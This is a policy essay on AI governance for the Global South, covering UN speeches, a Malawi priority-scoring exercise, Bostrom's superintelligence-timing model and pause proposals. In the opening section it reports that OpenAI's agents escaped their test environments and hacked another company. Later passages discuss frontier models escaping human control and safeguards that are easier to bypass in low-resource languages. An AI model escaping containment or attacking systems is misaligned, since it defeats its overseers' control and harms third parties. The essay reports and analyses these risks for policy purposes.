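Nigeria made one of the clearest cases for development in a speech that Vice President Kashim Shettima delivered for President Bola Tinubu (Premium Times, *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)*, 2026). Tinubu wanted to use AI in health care, schools and farming. He compared it to a knife, which an attacker can use to kill and a surgeon can use to save a life, and he attributed much of the anxiety about AI to people's distrust of one another.

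Tinubu also said that many developing countries spend heavily on debt at the expense of education, health care and infrastructure. This supports an economic argument for introducing AI quickly. Where people already die of malaria because their government is short of money, delaying a useful tool by a year also harms people. That harm is easy to overlook because nobody investigates a diagnosis that a clinic never made. Growth also pays for hospitals and computer security, which protect people from many dangers, including those from AI.

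The comparison with a knife leaves out the risk that AI agents act on their own. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments and hacked another company, which better relations between people would not have prevented.

Nigeria's position is also less one-sided than its remark about "paranoia" suggests. In the same speech, Tinubu listed cyberattacks among the dangers that no nation can keep out alone. That week the head of the country's technology agency, Kashifu Inuwa, said that new technologies must expand what people can do rather than deepen inequality (Vanguard's *UNGA 81* (2026)). On climate change, Tinubu refused to choose between development and cutting emissions, and asked for finance that reflects historical responsibility. Nigeria could take the same approach to AI by accepting safeguards if the countries that created the danger helped pay for them.

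### Present harms and corporate power

Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, have asked for much the same arrangement, although they are far more critical of the industry. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, published in July 2026, calls for "common but differentiated responsibilities" in AI. Under this principle, which comes from climate agreements, every state has duties, but those that did most to cause a problem and can best afford to solve it have larger ones.

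The coalitions see ownership as the main problem. They say a handful of American and Chinese corporations control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data centre capacity, while communities in the South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water. They want to end this extraction, hold companies to account, make data rules fairer and invest in publicly owned compute.

Png shares these concerns about labour and minerals, and is also concerned that poorer countries depend on foreign infrastructure and standards. Png cites a count in which Europe and North America accounted for 58 per cent of AI policy and governance frameworks and Africa for 1.4 per cent. A list of risks drawn up in Brussels might omit, for example, a digital identity system that cuts off a widow's pension because it cannot read her worn fingerprints. Png therefore wants people from the South to be treated as experts on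 how risks work locally.

The case for addressing these harms first is strong because they are already happening. A labour inspector can identify underpaid workers and help them without relying on forecasts about superintelligence. Concentrated ownership also matters to people who worry mainly about the future, because the companies that dominate AI today may later control far more powerful systems.

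But fairer ownership would not by itself make AI safe. Developers at a public data centre with well-paid staff could still train a model that escapes their control. More public compute would also mean more developers to supervise.

### Catastrophic risk as a Southern concern

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda et al., 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that poorer countries have particular reasons to fear advanced AI. It covers six risks: economic decline, deadlier wars, lasting dictatorship, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures to Western ones, and mass death if developers lose control of AI. Most of these risks depend on both a new AI capability and a country's existing weaknesses, so the same system could do more damage in one country than in another.

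The section on dictatorship is the most convincing. Soldiers ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse, or turn on the ruler who gave the order. AI-controlled weapons would remove that risk if they obeyed, and AI agents could watch his critics day and night at little cost. Courts, privacy laws and independent organisations might stop him, but they are weak in many countries in the Global South. Abungu and colleagues expect a similar problem with war. Some researchers doubt that armed groups in poor countries could obtain advanced weapons, but the paper cites reports that foreign powers already supply drones to the factions in Sudan.

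The evidence on manipulation is weaker. Abungu and colleagues cite surveys in which people in developing countries trust technology more, and add that less education makes people easier to deceive. But surveys in poorer countries often reach mainly educated people who are online, so most of the respondents who trust technology may not be the people with little schooling.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill rich and poor alike. But Abungu and colleagues consider mass deaths in the South particularly unjust because richer countries develop the technology and get most of the benefit, much as Bostrom and colleagues argued about the girl in Azerbaijan. Poor countries therefore have good grounds for complaint, but the argument is little help in deciding what to do. Abungu and colleagues accept that domestic rules have limited use, because people can get round a national block with software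 that disguises their location, and the data centres may be abroad.

They recommend that governments set up expert groups on highly capable AI, address its risks in national policy, and form coalitions to press leading companies and Western governments. None of this is expensive, so a poor country has good reason to put diplomatic effort into reducing catastrophic risk, but much less reason to spend its health budget on it.

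Abungu and colleagues may underestimate what individual governments can achieve. They wrote in December 2024 that they knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated AI use in its society. But in July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, and it lifted the order only after Meta agreed to changes. Brazil has over 200 million people, however, and a small country such as Belize would have less leverage because Meta would lose less by leaving.

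### Whether more AI is good in itself

Nigeria's government and the two coalitions disagree about who should own AI, but all three want the South to have more of it. Aneja and Gupta's criticism of the Global Dialogue's agenda also applies to that aim. They call AI "a brittle and risky technology" and want governments to ask whether it works in development projects at all.

The trials so far give them some support. The AI adviser in Kenya seems to have made struggling business owners worse off, and the tool in Nairobi's clinics reduced errors without clearly improving patients' recovery. But UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the UN's scientific panel finds that AI designed for specific tasks has already delivered documented benefits in health and agriculture. A health ministry could reasonably require each AI project to show better results than the same money would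 achieve without AI, for instance if spent on another nurse.

This scepticism is more useful for deciding what a government should buy than for deciding whether it needs an AI policy. A ministry can turn down a diagnostic tool, but it cannot stop patients from asking a free chatbot about their symptoms. The country's exporters will also have to compete with companies that use AI, whatever the ministry decides.

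### Whether safety is a rich-country worry

The claim that safety matters mainly to rich countries is partly true. A country with few computers has fewer systems to hack, and a village clinic with paper records can keep working through an attack that would close a hospital in London. But poorer countries are adopting digital payments and records faster than they are learning to protect them. In 2016 hackers working without AI tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million.

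The World Bank counts 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. That is about one team for every 3 million people in high-income countries and one for at least 100 million in low-income ones. There are about 25 low-income countries, so most have no team. The comparison is not exact. There are fewer than 90 high-income economies, so many of the 500 teams must belong to companies or universities. But companies in poor countries could use such teams too.

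Health systems show a similar weakness. If AI helped someone create a dangerous disease, the death toll would depend heavily on how quickly clinics noticed it. The Ebola epidemic that began in 2013 killed more than 11,000 people in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, where health workers and laboratories were scarce. Yet when an infected traveller reached Lagos in 2014, Nigerian officials used staff and methods from their polio campaign to trace his contacts, and only eight people died. A poor country can therefore respond very well to a particular danger, and planners should look for such strengths rather than assume it has none.

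Many governments also cannot test the AI their citizens use. This is especially serious for low-resource languages, which have little digital text for developers to train on. The scientific panel finds that models perform worse in many of these languages and that their safeguards are easier to bypass in some of them. A Chichewa speaker in Malawi may therefore get worse medical advice than an English speaker, and less protection against harmful answers. This also affects rich countries, because a criminal anywhere can use a language with weak safeguards.

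This evidence suggests that poor countries are less exposed to some AI risks but tend to suffer more from those that reach them. A planner has to score exposure and vulnerability separately to see which matters more in a particular case.

### A priority exercise for Malawi

Malawi has about 22 million people, most of whom depend on farming. Suppose its government scores six issues from 1 to 5 on four measures. Exposure is how likely a danger or benefit is to reach people, and how many it would reach. Vulnerability is how badly the danger would hurt them or, for a benefit, how much they need it. Influence is how much the government could change the outcome, and affordability is how cheap it would be to act. The scores are illustrative, and Malawian officials would need to replace them with their own.

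| Issue | Exposure | Vulnerability | Influence | Affordability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming advice by phone in Chichewa | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Cyberattacks on banks and public services | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| State surveillance of critics | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| AI support for clinics | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| An epidemic that someone created with AI | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

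Some of these scores reflect recent events. In 2024 Malawi stopped issuing passports for weeks after what its president described as a cyberattack by hackers demanding a ransom. Surveillance gets only 3 for vulnerability because Malawi's judges have shown unusual independence, most notably in 2020, when they annulled a presidential election.

The government then has to decide how much each measure counts. It could weight them all equally. If it cared mostly about the stakes, it might give 45 per cent each to exposure and vulnerability and 5 per cent each to the other two. Cyberattacks would then score:

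0.45 × 4 + 0.45 × 5 + 0.05 × 4 + 0.05 × 3 = 4.40

If it cared mostly about what it could achieve, it might reverse those weights.

| Issue | Equal weights | Mostly stakes | Mostly achievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming advice | 4.25 (1st) | 4.45 (2nd) | 4.05 (2nd) |
| Cyberattacks | 4.00 (2nd) | 4.40 (3rd) | 3.60 (3rd) |
| State surveillance | 3.75 (3rd) | 3.15 (6th) | 4.35 (1st) |
| Loss of control | 3.50 (4th) | 4.70 (1st) | 2.30 (5th) |
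| Clinics | 3.25 (5th) | 3.85 (4th) | 2.65 (4th) |
| Epidemic | 3.00 (6th) | 3.80 (5th) | 2.20 (6th) |

Surveillance moves from last place to first as the weights change, and loss of control drops from first to fifth. Farming advice and cyber defence stay in the top three throughout, so ministers who disagree about the weights could still agree to start with those two.

The result also depends on disputed scores. An official who thought a loss of control unlikely might give it 2 for exposure, which would put it last under equal weights. If Malawi joined a strong coalition of African states, its influence might rise from 1 to 3, and loss of control would tie with cyberattacks for second. In a country with weaker courts, surveillance might score 5 for vulnerability and tie for first. But officials there might be reluctant to score it that high because their own government would be the danger,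 so someone outside the government should score that row.

Another drawback of adding the scores is that an issue can rank highly even if the government can do almost nothing about it. Multiplying the four scores reduces this problem. Farming advice gets 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 320, cyberattacks get 240, and loss of control gets only 75. Longtermists would object that a scale capped at 5 lets human extinction score only slightly higher than a bank robbery, though it is far worse. If the scale had no upper limit, loss of control would need a vulnerability score of 22 to overtake farming advice. The choice of scale therefore partly determines how much weight catastrophe gets, and the government should make that choice openly.

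### Shared remedies and competing claims

Some measures would help with several of these issues at once. A cyber response team could protect the mobile payments that businesses rely on, help fraud victims and detect an AI agent that had escaped its developer. Test questions written by Chichewa speakers could show whether an AI farming adviser is accurate and whether its safeguards work. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the scientific panel found that data and the rules for managing them are the most reusable investment but currently get the least money.

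The panel also suggests that countries build AI for specific tasks or adapt open-weight models to local needs, which would let them avoid many risks while they prepare to share in the benefits. This is sensible advice about the risks of a country's own AI, but it doesn't protect the country from AI developed elsewhere. Malawi, for example, could limit itself to a crop-disease app and still be harmed by a frontier model that escaped human control in California.

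Catastrophic risk, present harm and development compete most directly for skilled officials. An official who spends three months preparing for UN negotiations cannot use that time to check how a bank uses AI. The priorities can also compete for money. A large building such as a national data centre may use up funds that would have paid for dozens of smaller projects.

Other conflicts would remain even if money were plentiful. A cyber unit that can trace a ransomware gang can also trace a journalist's sources. Abungu and colleagues report that some African governments already use AI in drones and surveillance against extremist groups, and people who live near those groups may welcome the protection. A government could require a judge's permission for each search and publish the number of requests, but this would slow urgent investigations.

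Neighbouring countries could ease the shortage of officials by sharing some of the work. Malawi shares Chichewa with Zambia and Mozambique, where it is often called Nyanja, so the three governments could jointly pay for one set of test questions and one team to run the tests.

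## Deciding how fast to go

Malawi and its neighbours could write their test questions within a year, but they have no say in how soon a more capable model makes the results out of date. A few companies set the pace of frontier development, and their choice affects who is harmed, whether or not they think of it that way. If they go slowly, a cancer patient may die a year before AI would have found a cure. Rushing exposes everyone to a greater risk of catastrophe and gives a call-centre worker in Manila less time to find other work.

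### The case against waiting

Bostrom, whose 2014 book helped make superintelligence a public worry, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that most people alive today would lose from a long delay. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so people are not safe even if superintelligence is never built.

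The argument takes a person-affecting perspective, counting only the interests of people who already exist. Longtermists would also give great weight to future generations, and Bostrom himself found in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely.

The average person alive today has about 40 years left, which is roughly the world's life expectancy of 73 minus its median age of just over 30. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If x is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone, an immediate launch gives people a longer expected life than no launch at all when:

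(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds if x is below 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97 per cent. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the gain, and would be 33 per cent if success added only 20 years to the average life.

### How long to wait for safety

Developers can also launch later, once researchers have made the system safer. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent today and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But the average person has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during that year, and would have had an 80 per cent chance of a very long life if the launch had been immediate. Waiting therefore also lowers their chance of that long life by about 2 points, which roughly offsets the gain in safety, so the best delay is short.

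Bostrom's formula for the best delay in years is:

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1 ÷ 40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1 ÷ 1,400). The rate of safety progress, r, equals −ln(1 − g) if the risk falls by a fraction g each year. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. The formula gives these delays:

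| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research achieves almost nothing, people die waiting for no benefit, and if research is very fast, the work is soon done. The oddest result is in the top row, where the best choice is to launch immediately despite a 50% chance of extinction, because nobody is making the system safer. Most people would probably conclude instead that someone should improve the research.

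The best delay is longer if people care less about years in the distant future, or if they dislike gambling with their lives (few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once). It is shorter if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer.

Bostrom also thinks a pause is most useful late, after developers have a working system but before they deploy it widely. They could then study the real system, and perhaps use it to speed up the safety work. The paper recommends moving quickly towards that point and then being ready to stop for months or a few years. It also recommends deciding when to launch based on test results, since a date fixed in advance can't take them into account.

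### Whether the poor should want it sooner

The best time to launch superintelligence differs from person to person. By the same calculation, someone with ten years left to live should accept a risk of up to 99.3 per cent, and may not survive a delay that would matter little to a healthy teenager. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are hard lose less if the launch goes wrong and gain more if it goes well. The old, the sick and the poor should therefore want superintelligence sooner than healthy, comfortable people do. Prioritarians give extra weight to benefits for the worst off, so they should favour an earlier launch than someone who weighs everyone's interests equally.

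Young people have more time to wait, but Bostrom says that poor countries' young populations don't reverse the argument, because life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest countries. The gap narrows if you count the average years that people of all ages have left, but people in the poorer countries still have fewer.

The answer also depends on what makes a person badly off. If the worst off are those with the fewest years left, the old have the strongest claim and the launch should come sooner. If the worst off are those who die before about 70, the young have the strongest claim, and they can wait and have the most to lose from a disaster. Half of Malawians are under about 18, so on the second view Malawi should prefer a slower path. Bostrom rejects that view because people mostly dread extreme old age for its illness and loneliness, which superintelligence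 might end. Even now, old people value their lives more than others assume. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health.

The claim that poor people have less to lose is more troubling. A medical ethics committee would not let a company run its most dangerous drug trial in a slum on the grounds that the residents' lives were already short. It would ask why they were short, and whether something safer could help. Malaria still kills around 600,000 people a year, mostly young African children, although the drugs that cure it are cheap. Bostrom accepts that it could make sense to wait longer for superintelligence if death rates were about to fall for other reasons. Bednets, vaccines and clinics could lower death rates in poor countries without any risk of extinction, so a planner who cites the prioritarian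 argument for haste should also support paying for them.

### If the benefits do not reach everyone

Bostrom's calculation assumes that everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. He notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others but leaves that question outside the paper's scope, though it may be the most important one for people in poorer countries.

Suppose that a person has only a chance a of receiving the benefits, and otherwise keeps the 40 years they would have had anyway. They gain from an immediate launch when:

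(1 − x) × [a × 1,400 + (1 − a) × 40] > 40

At a = 0.1, the expression in square brackets is 176 years and the threshold falls to 77 per cent. The figures in the table are illustrative and are not Bostrom's. They also cover the case where success adds only 20 years, which might be a better guess for a village that gets some new medicines but no cure for ageing.

| Chance of receiving the benefits | Highest acceptable risk if they extend life to 1,400 years | Highest acceptable risk if they add 20 years |
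|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 33% |
| 10% | 77% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |

Unequal access can reverse the prioritarian argument. A Californian who has 40 years left and is certain to benefit should accept a risk of up to 97 per cent, but a Malawian who has 30 years left and a 1 per cent chance of benefiting should accept only up to 31 per cent, although the Malawian is poorer and will die sooner. People with a lower chance of access should also prefer a longer delay. If the risk is 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay for someone with 40 years left is eight months with certain access, almost three years with a 10 per cent chance of access, and about 13 years with a 1 per cent chance.

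Supporters of haste can argue that even a small chance of 1,400 extra years of life is worth a lot. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, a one in 300 chance of access would be enough for a person to prefer an immediate launch to none. If the benefits added only 20 years, the person would need a 22 per cent chance. Supporters can also argue that sharing may cost very little. If superintelligence made the world as rich as Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn imagined in 2018, a tiny fraction of world output could pay for everyone's treatment. Access would then depend mostly on the owners' choices, and a promise to share would be one of the strongest arguments for going faster.

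Late access is much better than none, but people still die waiting for it. Effective combination therapy for HIV reached rich countries in 1996, yet by 2003 only about 100,000 of the several million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed it were receiving it. If the cure for ageing took 20 years to arrive, about two in five people would die before they got it. The threshold would still be 95 per cent, because those who survived would gain so much. A plan can therefore look attractive for a population on average even when millions of its members would die waiting.

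The model also leaves out income. It assumes that people who miss the benefits keep the life they had, but cheap AI could put the Manila call-centre worker out of work and deprive the Philippine government of tax revenue. No risk would be acceptable to someone who could only lose. A slower path would at least give the government time to build a safety net.

### Objections about consent and the future

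In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that nobody has asked the people affected whether they consent to superintelligence. A surgeon can operate on one patient and not the next, but superintelligence would affect all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people at once. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but proposes that developers should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

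This rule would give the Global South most of the votes. China, India and the United States have about 39 per cent of the world's people, so even all three agreeing would not make a majority. But it is hard to see how anyone would hold the vote. Surveys show that many people in India and Kenya have heard nothing about AI, and a government's signature is weak evidence of what its citizens want. The rule would also let a healthy majority refuse a treatment that a dying minority wanted. The rule is more realistic as a reason to give many countries a vote on how much risk is acceptable than as a plan for a global referendum.

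Haggstrom also objects that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Many want humanity to continue after they die, and would be appalled by an offer of a thousand years of life that came with a large chance of everyone being killed. Bostrom discusses people's love for their children, but argues that it is roughly balanced by love for parents and grandparents, who would benefit from faster AI development. This argument leaves out concern for people who have not been born.

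Other critics add that some outcomes could be worse than extinction. A small group that kept control of a superintelligent system could dominate everyone else forever, and the people with the least power today would be most at risk. Some also ask why the paper treats superintelligence as the main route to longer lives, when ordinary medical research might extend them more safely.

Bostrom has replied that the person-affecting view is only one part of a reasonable ethical outlook, and that it helps to work out what each part implies before combining them. The paper studies that one view and states that this analysis does not by itself support any policy. Bostrom also observes that governments use a much narrower standard, since they pay little attention even to living people in other countries. On medical research, he replies that better treatments for ageing would justify a longer wait, but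 that progress so far has been slow.

These are reasonable defences of the paper as philosophy. Haggstrom worries that politicians will remember the surgery analogy and forget the assumptions behind it, and that a writer who publishes the case for haste before the case for future generations bears some responsibility for this. The replies deal more with whose welfare should count than with who should decide, and the second question is at least as pressing for people in poorer countries.

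### What a single company can do

Bostrom distinguishes pauses by who imposes them. In the simplest kind, a leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new law. It also ends by itself when a rival catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is close to this model. In September, its chief executive had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Amodei also takes the harm of delay seriously. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

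About 7 million people die in six weeks, by Bostrom's count of daily deaths. Anthropic's delay would cause that many deaths only if it postponed every cure by six weeks and the cures prevented every death, and neither is likely. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. A company cannot reduce the risk very much in that time either.

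The length of such a pause depends on the developer's lead over its competitors. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the initial risk were 50 per cent and fell by a tenth each year, the best delay in Bostrom's basic model would be over nine years, which is longer than any company could wait alone.

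Anthropic made the decision itself and announced the delay on 30 November, after it had begun. Deciding this way is defensible for a short precaution, since a six-week pause does not endanger anyone the way a reckless launch would, but it is a poor precedent for decisions about when to start again.

For longer delays, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with access like that of employees, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. All five could make people in poorer countries safer. None of the headings concerns their access to AI, and if the US Congress passed such a law, only Americans would have elected the legislators who wrote it.

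Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that one country's law would not be enough. Making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first. A country like Kenya has no obvious role in either position. An agreement between the United States and China could protect Kenyans from a catastrophe, but it could equally set the terms on which they may use AI.

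OpenAI's proposal of the same day came from its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed the idea of pacing in September without helping to work out the details. Altman and Brockman suggested that AI labs agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. This is a stronger commitment than a six-week delay, but the agreement would be among the labs. The post's national focus suits governments that have a frontier company to regulate, which most governments do not.

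### What governments have proposed

The Finnish and Norwegian call does not ask for a pause, but mandatory testing would delay some releases. The international institution it suggests could convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The full text, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, treats access as a goal and mentions AI's potential to improve lives, but does not estimate how much harm a delay would cause or who would suffer it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that France, Japan, India, the United Kingdom and the two leading powers were missing from the call a day after its launch.

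The follow-up in Paris on 9 November had a narrower membership and more precise commitments. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) was initially signed by the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and by ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. No government from Africa, Latin America or South Asia signed. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. A regulator in Lilongwe could use that repository without having signed anything, but would have had no influence over which dangers the evaluators tested for, or in which languages.

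### Pakistan's warning

At the Security Council in September, the United States rejected international controls on AI and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took a position that matched neither. The Express Tribune's *Pakistan warns against AI-driven inequality* (2026) reports that he welcomed the recognition that competition is driving a race nobody can win safely. He also said people must keep control over how fast AI's capabilities grow, according to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026).

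Dar objected to letting a few countries or companies set the pace while restrictions held everyone else back. Dar warned that this would widen existing divides and could turn a safety agenda into "a strategy of technological exclusion". Everyone would bear the risks of uncontrolled AI, so Dar argued that decisions about those risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals", and wanted governments to settle these questions in UN forums open to all states.

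Pakistan's proposal comes closest of these to accounting for the losses of countries that a slowdown might hold back, but it is less clear about how to prevent those losses. Pakistan is also a founding member of China's new AI organisation, which is not a universal forum. A body of 193 states could take years to agree on a threshold that a model might cross in months.

Whether rules on the pace of AI development shut out poorer countries depends largely on what they restrict. A cap on the capability of all new models would stop the leaders first, and developers in Karachi or Nairobi could keep improving their models until they reached it. A licence that required millions of dollars of testing would favour companies that can already afford it. A rule that restricted only public release would favour the leaders most, because they could keep using their best models internally while everyone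 else waited. Rich countries worry about being shut out too. The brief American suspension of two Anthropic models confirmed European fears about depending on the United States, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

This also complicates Bostrom's advice to pause late. A pause would do most for safety at the point when one or two developers have a superintelligent system and nobody else does. Even if they paused for good reasons, they would hold enormous power over everyone else.

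### When a slower path would be fair

A fair slowdown would delay new frontier models but not the use of AI that already exists. Most of what a clinic in rural Malawi could gain in the next few years would come from models already released, together with electricity, staff and medicines. A year's delay to the next frontier model would do that clinic little harm if the same year brought it a reliable tool in Chichewa. A plan should therefore list the models and uses it does not restrict. It could also require companies that save money by postponing a large training run to spend some of it on adapting older models for poorer countries.

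The delay also has to improve safety. In Bostrom's model, waiting is worthwhile if safety work makes moderate progress but not if it makes almost none, so developers should publish what they intend to fix, how much they are spending on it and what they have found. Tests should also cover languages in which safeguards are weak. If a year of work produced no measurable improvement, the planners would have to change the research or justify the delay another way.

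Restrictions should depend on what a system can do rather than on who owns it. They should also cover the developer's own use of a model, and outside evaluators should check compliance. A university in Lagos that trains a modest model for Yoruba poses little danger of a global catastrophe, and should not need the same paperwork as a company with a hundred thousand chips. A country could object that a cap would keep it behind permanently. To address this, the rules should let newcomers reach the same level as the leaders and offer them safe access to any systems above the cap, though few could afford to catch up without help.

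People who bear the risk should help decide how much of it is acceptable. The framework Guterres wants could be a place to start. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that governments might begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements. A wide group of states could settle these, along with the promises about access, and leave inspections to a smaller group. In an emergency, the smaller group might have to stop a training run before consulting the others, but it would have less reason to restart one without consulting them.

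Promises of access need to come before the slowdown, while the leading developers still want other countries' cooperation. They matter just as much if the world goes fast. In the illustration above, raising a person's chance of receiving the benefits from 1 to 10 per cent triples the risk they can reasonably accept and shortens the delay that is best for them by about ten years. So someone who wants superintelligence soon has good reason to secure access for Malawians first.

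Finally, a slowdown needs a way to end. Bostrom warns that a short pause could become a permanent ban, push the work into secret or military projects, or leave so much unused computing power that progress is dangerously sudden when it resumes. A permanent ban could suit rich countries, whose citizens can expect to live past 80 without superintelligence. A plan can guard against one by setting an expiry date for the slowdown, requiring a new vote to extend it, and giving poorer countries enough votes that rich countries cannot keep extending it alone.

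## Sharing compute, model access and money

If a plan promises Malawians a better chance of benefiting from advanced AI, someone has to supply something specific, such as chips, a model that works in Chichewa, or cash. A report from the British research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), compares three approaches: sharing the resources that go into AI development, access to finished models, or the financial proceeds.

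Some supporters of sharing compute, model access and money want faster growth and better services in poorer countries. Others want technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs and values. Governments that host leading AI companies may have geopolitical motives, such as winning allies, export markets or support for safety rules.

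| What a donor shares | Growth | Self-determination | Geopolitical aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, data and training | Helps slowly, through local firms | Serves this motive best | May strengthen rivals |
| Access to models | Helps quickly where people have power and internet | Weak, unless the weights are open | Wins customers, and the donor can withdraw it |
| Money | Most flexible, since people can spend it on anything | Weak, because the technology stays where it is | Can reward cooperation |

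No single approach serves every motive, so Clare, Manning and Dennis conclude in a summary of the report that a full scheme would probably combine them. Donors and recipients may also want different things. A government that wants other countries to use its companies' models has good reason to subsidise subscriptions, but little reason to train engineers who would build competing models. Wiaterek and Snoeij compare this kind of sharing to foreign aid, which powerful states also use to gain influence. They add that fewer middle-sized countries can supply AI than can give aid, so a recipient that dislikes the terms has fewer alternative suppliers.

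### Pooling compute

Donors can share compute by building a common pool or by paying for time on a commercial cloud. Dennis and colleagues compare a pool to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where many states pay for machines that none of them would buy alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls sharing compute "positive redistribution" and contrasts it with policies that keep chips away from particular countries. The United States has both shared compute and restricted chips, so a country that accepts donated chips should find out which policy takes precedence.

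Take a pool of 1,000 AI chips that several East African governments share. The figures here are illustrative. Each chip costs $40,000 with its server and networking and lasts five years, or $8 million a year for the whole pool. Electricity costs another $1.5 million, and staff, buildings and connections cost $2.5 million, for a total of $12 million. The pool can supply 8.76 million chip-hours a year (1,000 × 8,760), so the cost of each hour of use depends on how busy the chips are:

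- Busy 80 per cent of the time: $12 million ÷ 7.0 million hours = $1.71
- Busy 20 per cent of the time: $12 million ÷ 1.75 million hours = $6.85

If a commercial cloud charged $2.50 an hour, the pool would have to keep its chips busy more than 55 per cent of the time to be cheaper. Keeping them that busy takes a lot of engineers with data to work on, a problem that Dennis and colleagues call resource interdependence.

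With cloud credits, donors pay only for the hours people use. The credits can cover bare machines for experienced engineers or ready-made tools for everyone else. But the cloud company keeps the machines and can end the arrangement. A sensible order would be to start with credits, find out how much computing local developers need, and buy chips once demand is steady.

The host government can regulate a shared compute pool, the donors usually decide who may use it, and the country that exports the chips may insist on monitoring. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes "controlled cross-border flows" of compute, algorithms, data and applications, modelled on the technology-transfer provisions in world trade law. Who controls these flows matters to the pool's members, because if the host country's ministries get priority, its neighbours will have paid for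 a data centre that mainly serves the host.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that "bridge powers" outside the United States and China build advanced AI together, citing CERN and Airbus as precedents. A third source of advanced AI would give poorer countries more bargaining power even if they were only customers. They would gain more if they held a small share in the project and could vote on which languages and uses it prioritized.

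### Training people, and the UN's Global Fund

Training researchers is cheap compared with buying chips, but the researchers may leave. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022, according to figures cited by Dennis and colleagues. A scholarship programme that doesn't lead to local jobs could therefore end up subsidising employers abroad. Dennis and colleagues recommend pairing university courses and research grants with jobs in the researchers' own countries. A regional compute pool could provide some of those jobs.

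In July 2026, AI centres from four continents founded a UN-backed network in Geneva. Fudan University's AI governance centre led the preparations with partners from Senegal, India and other countries. The university reports that the network covers 19 countries and organisations. Its members plan to develop courses together and widen the use of open compute and data.

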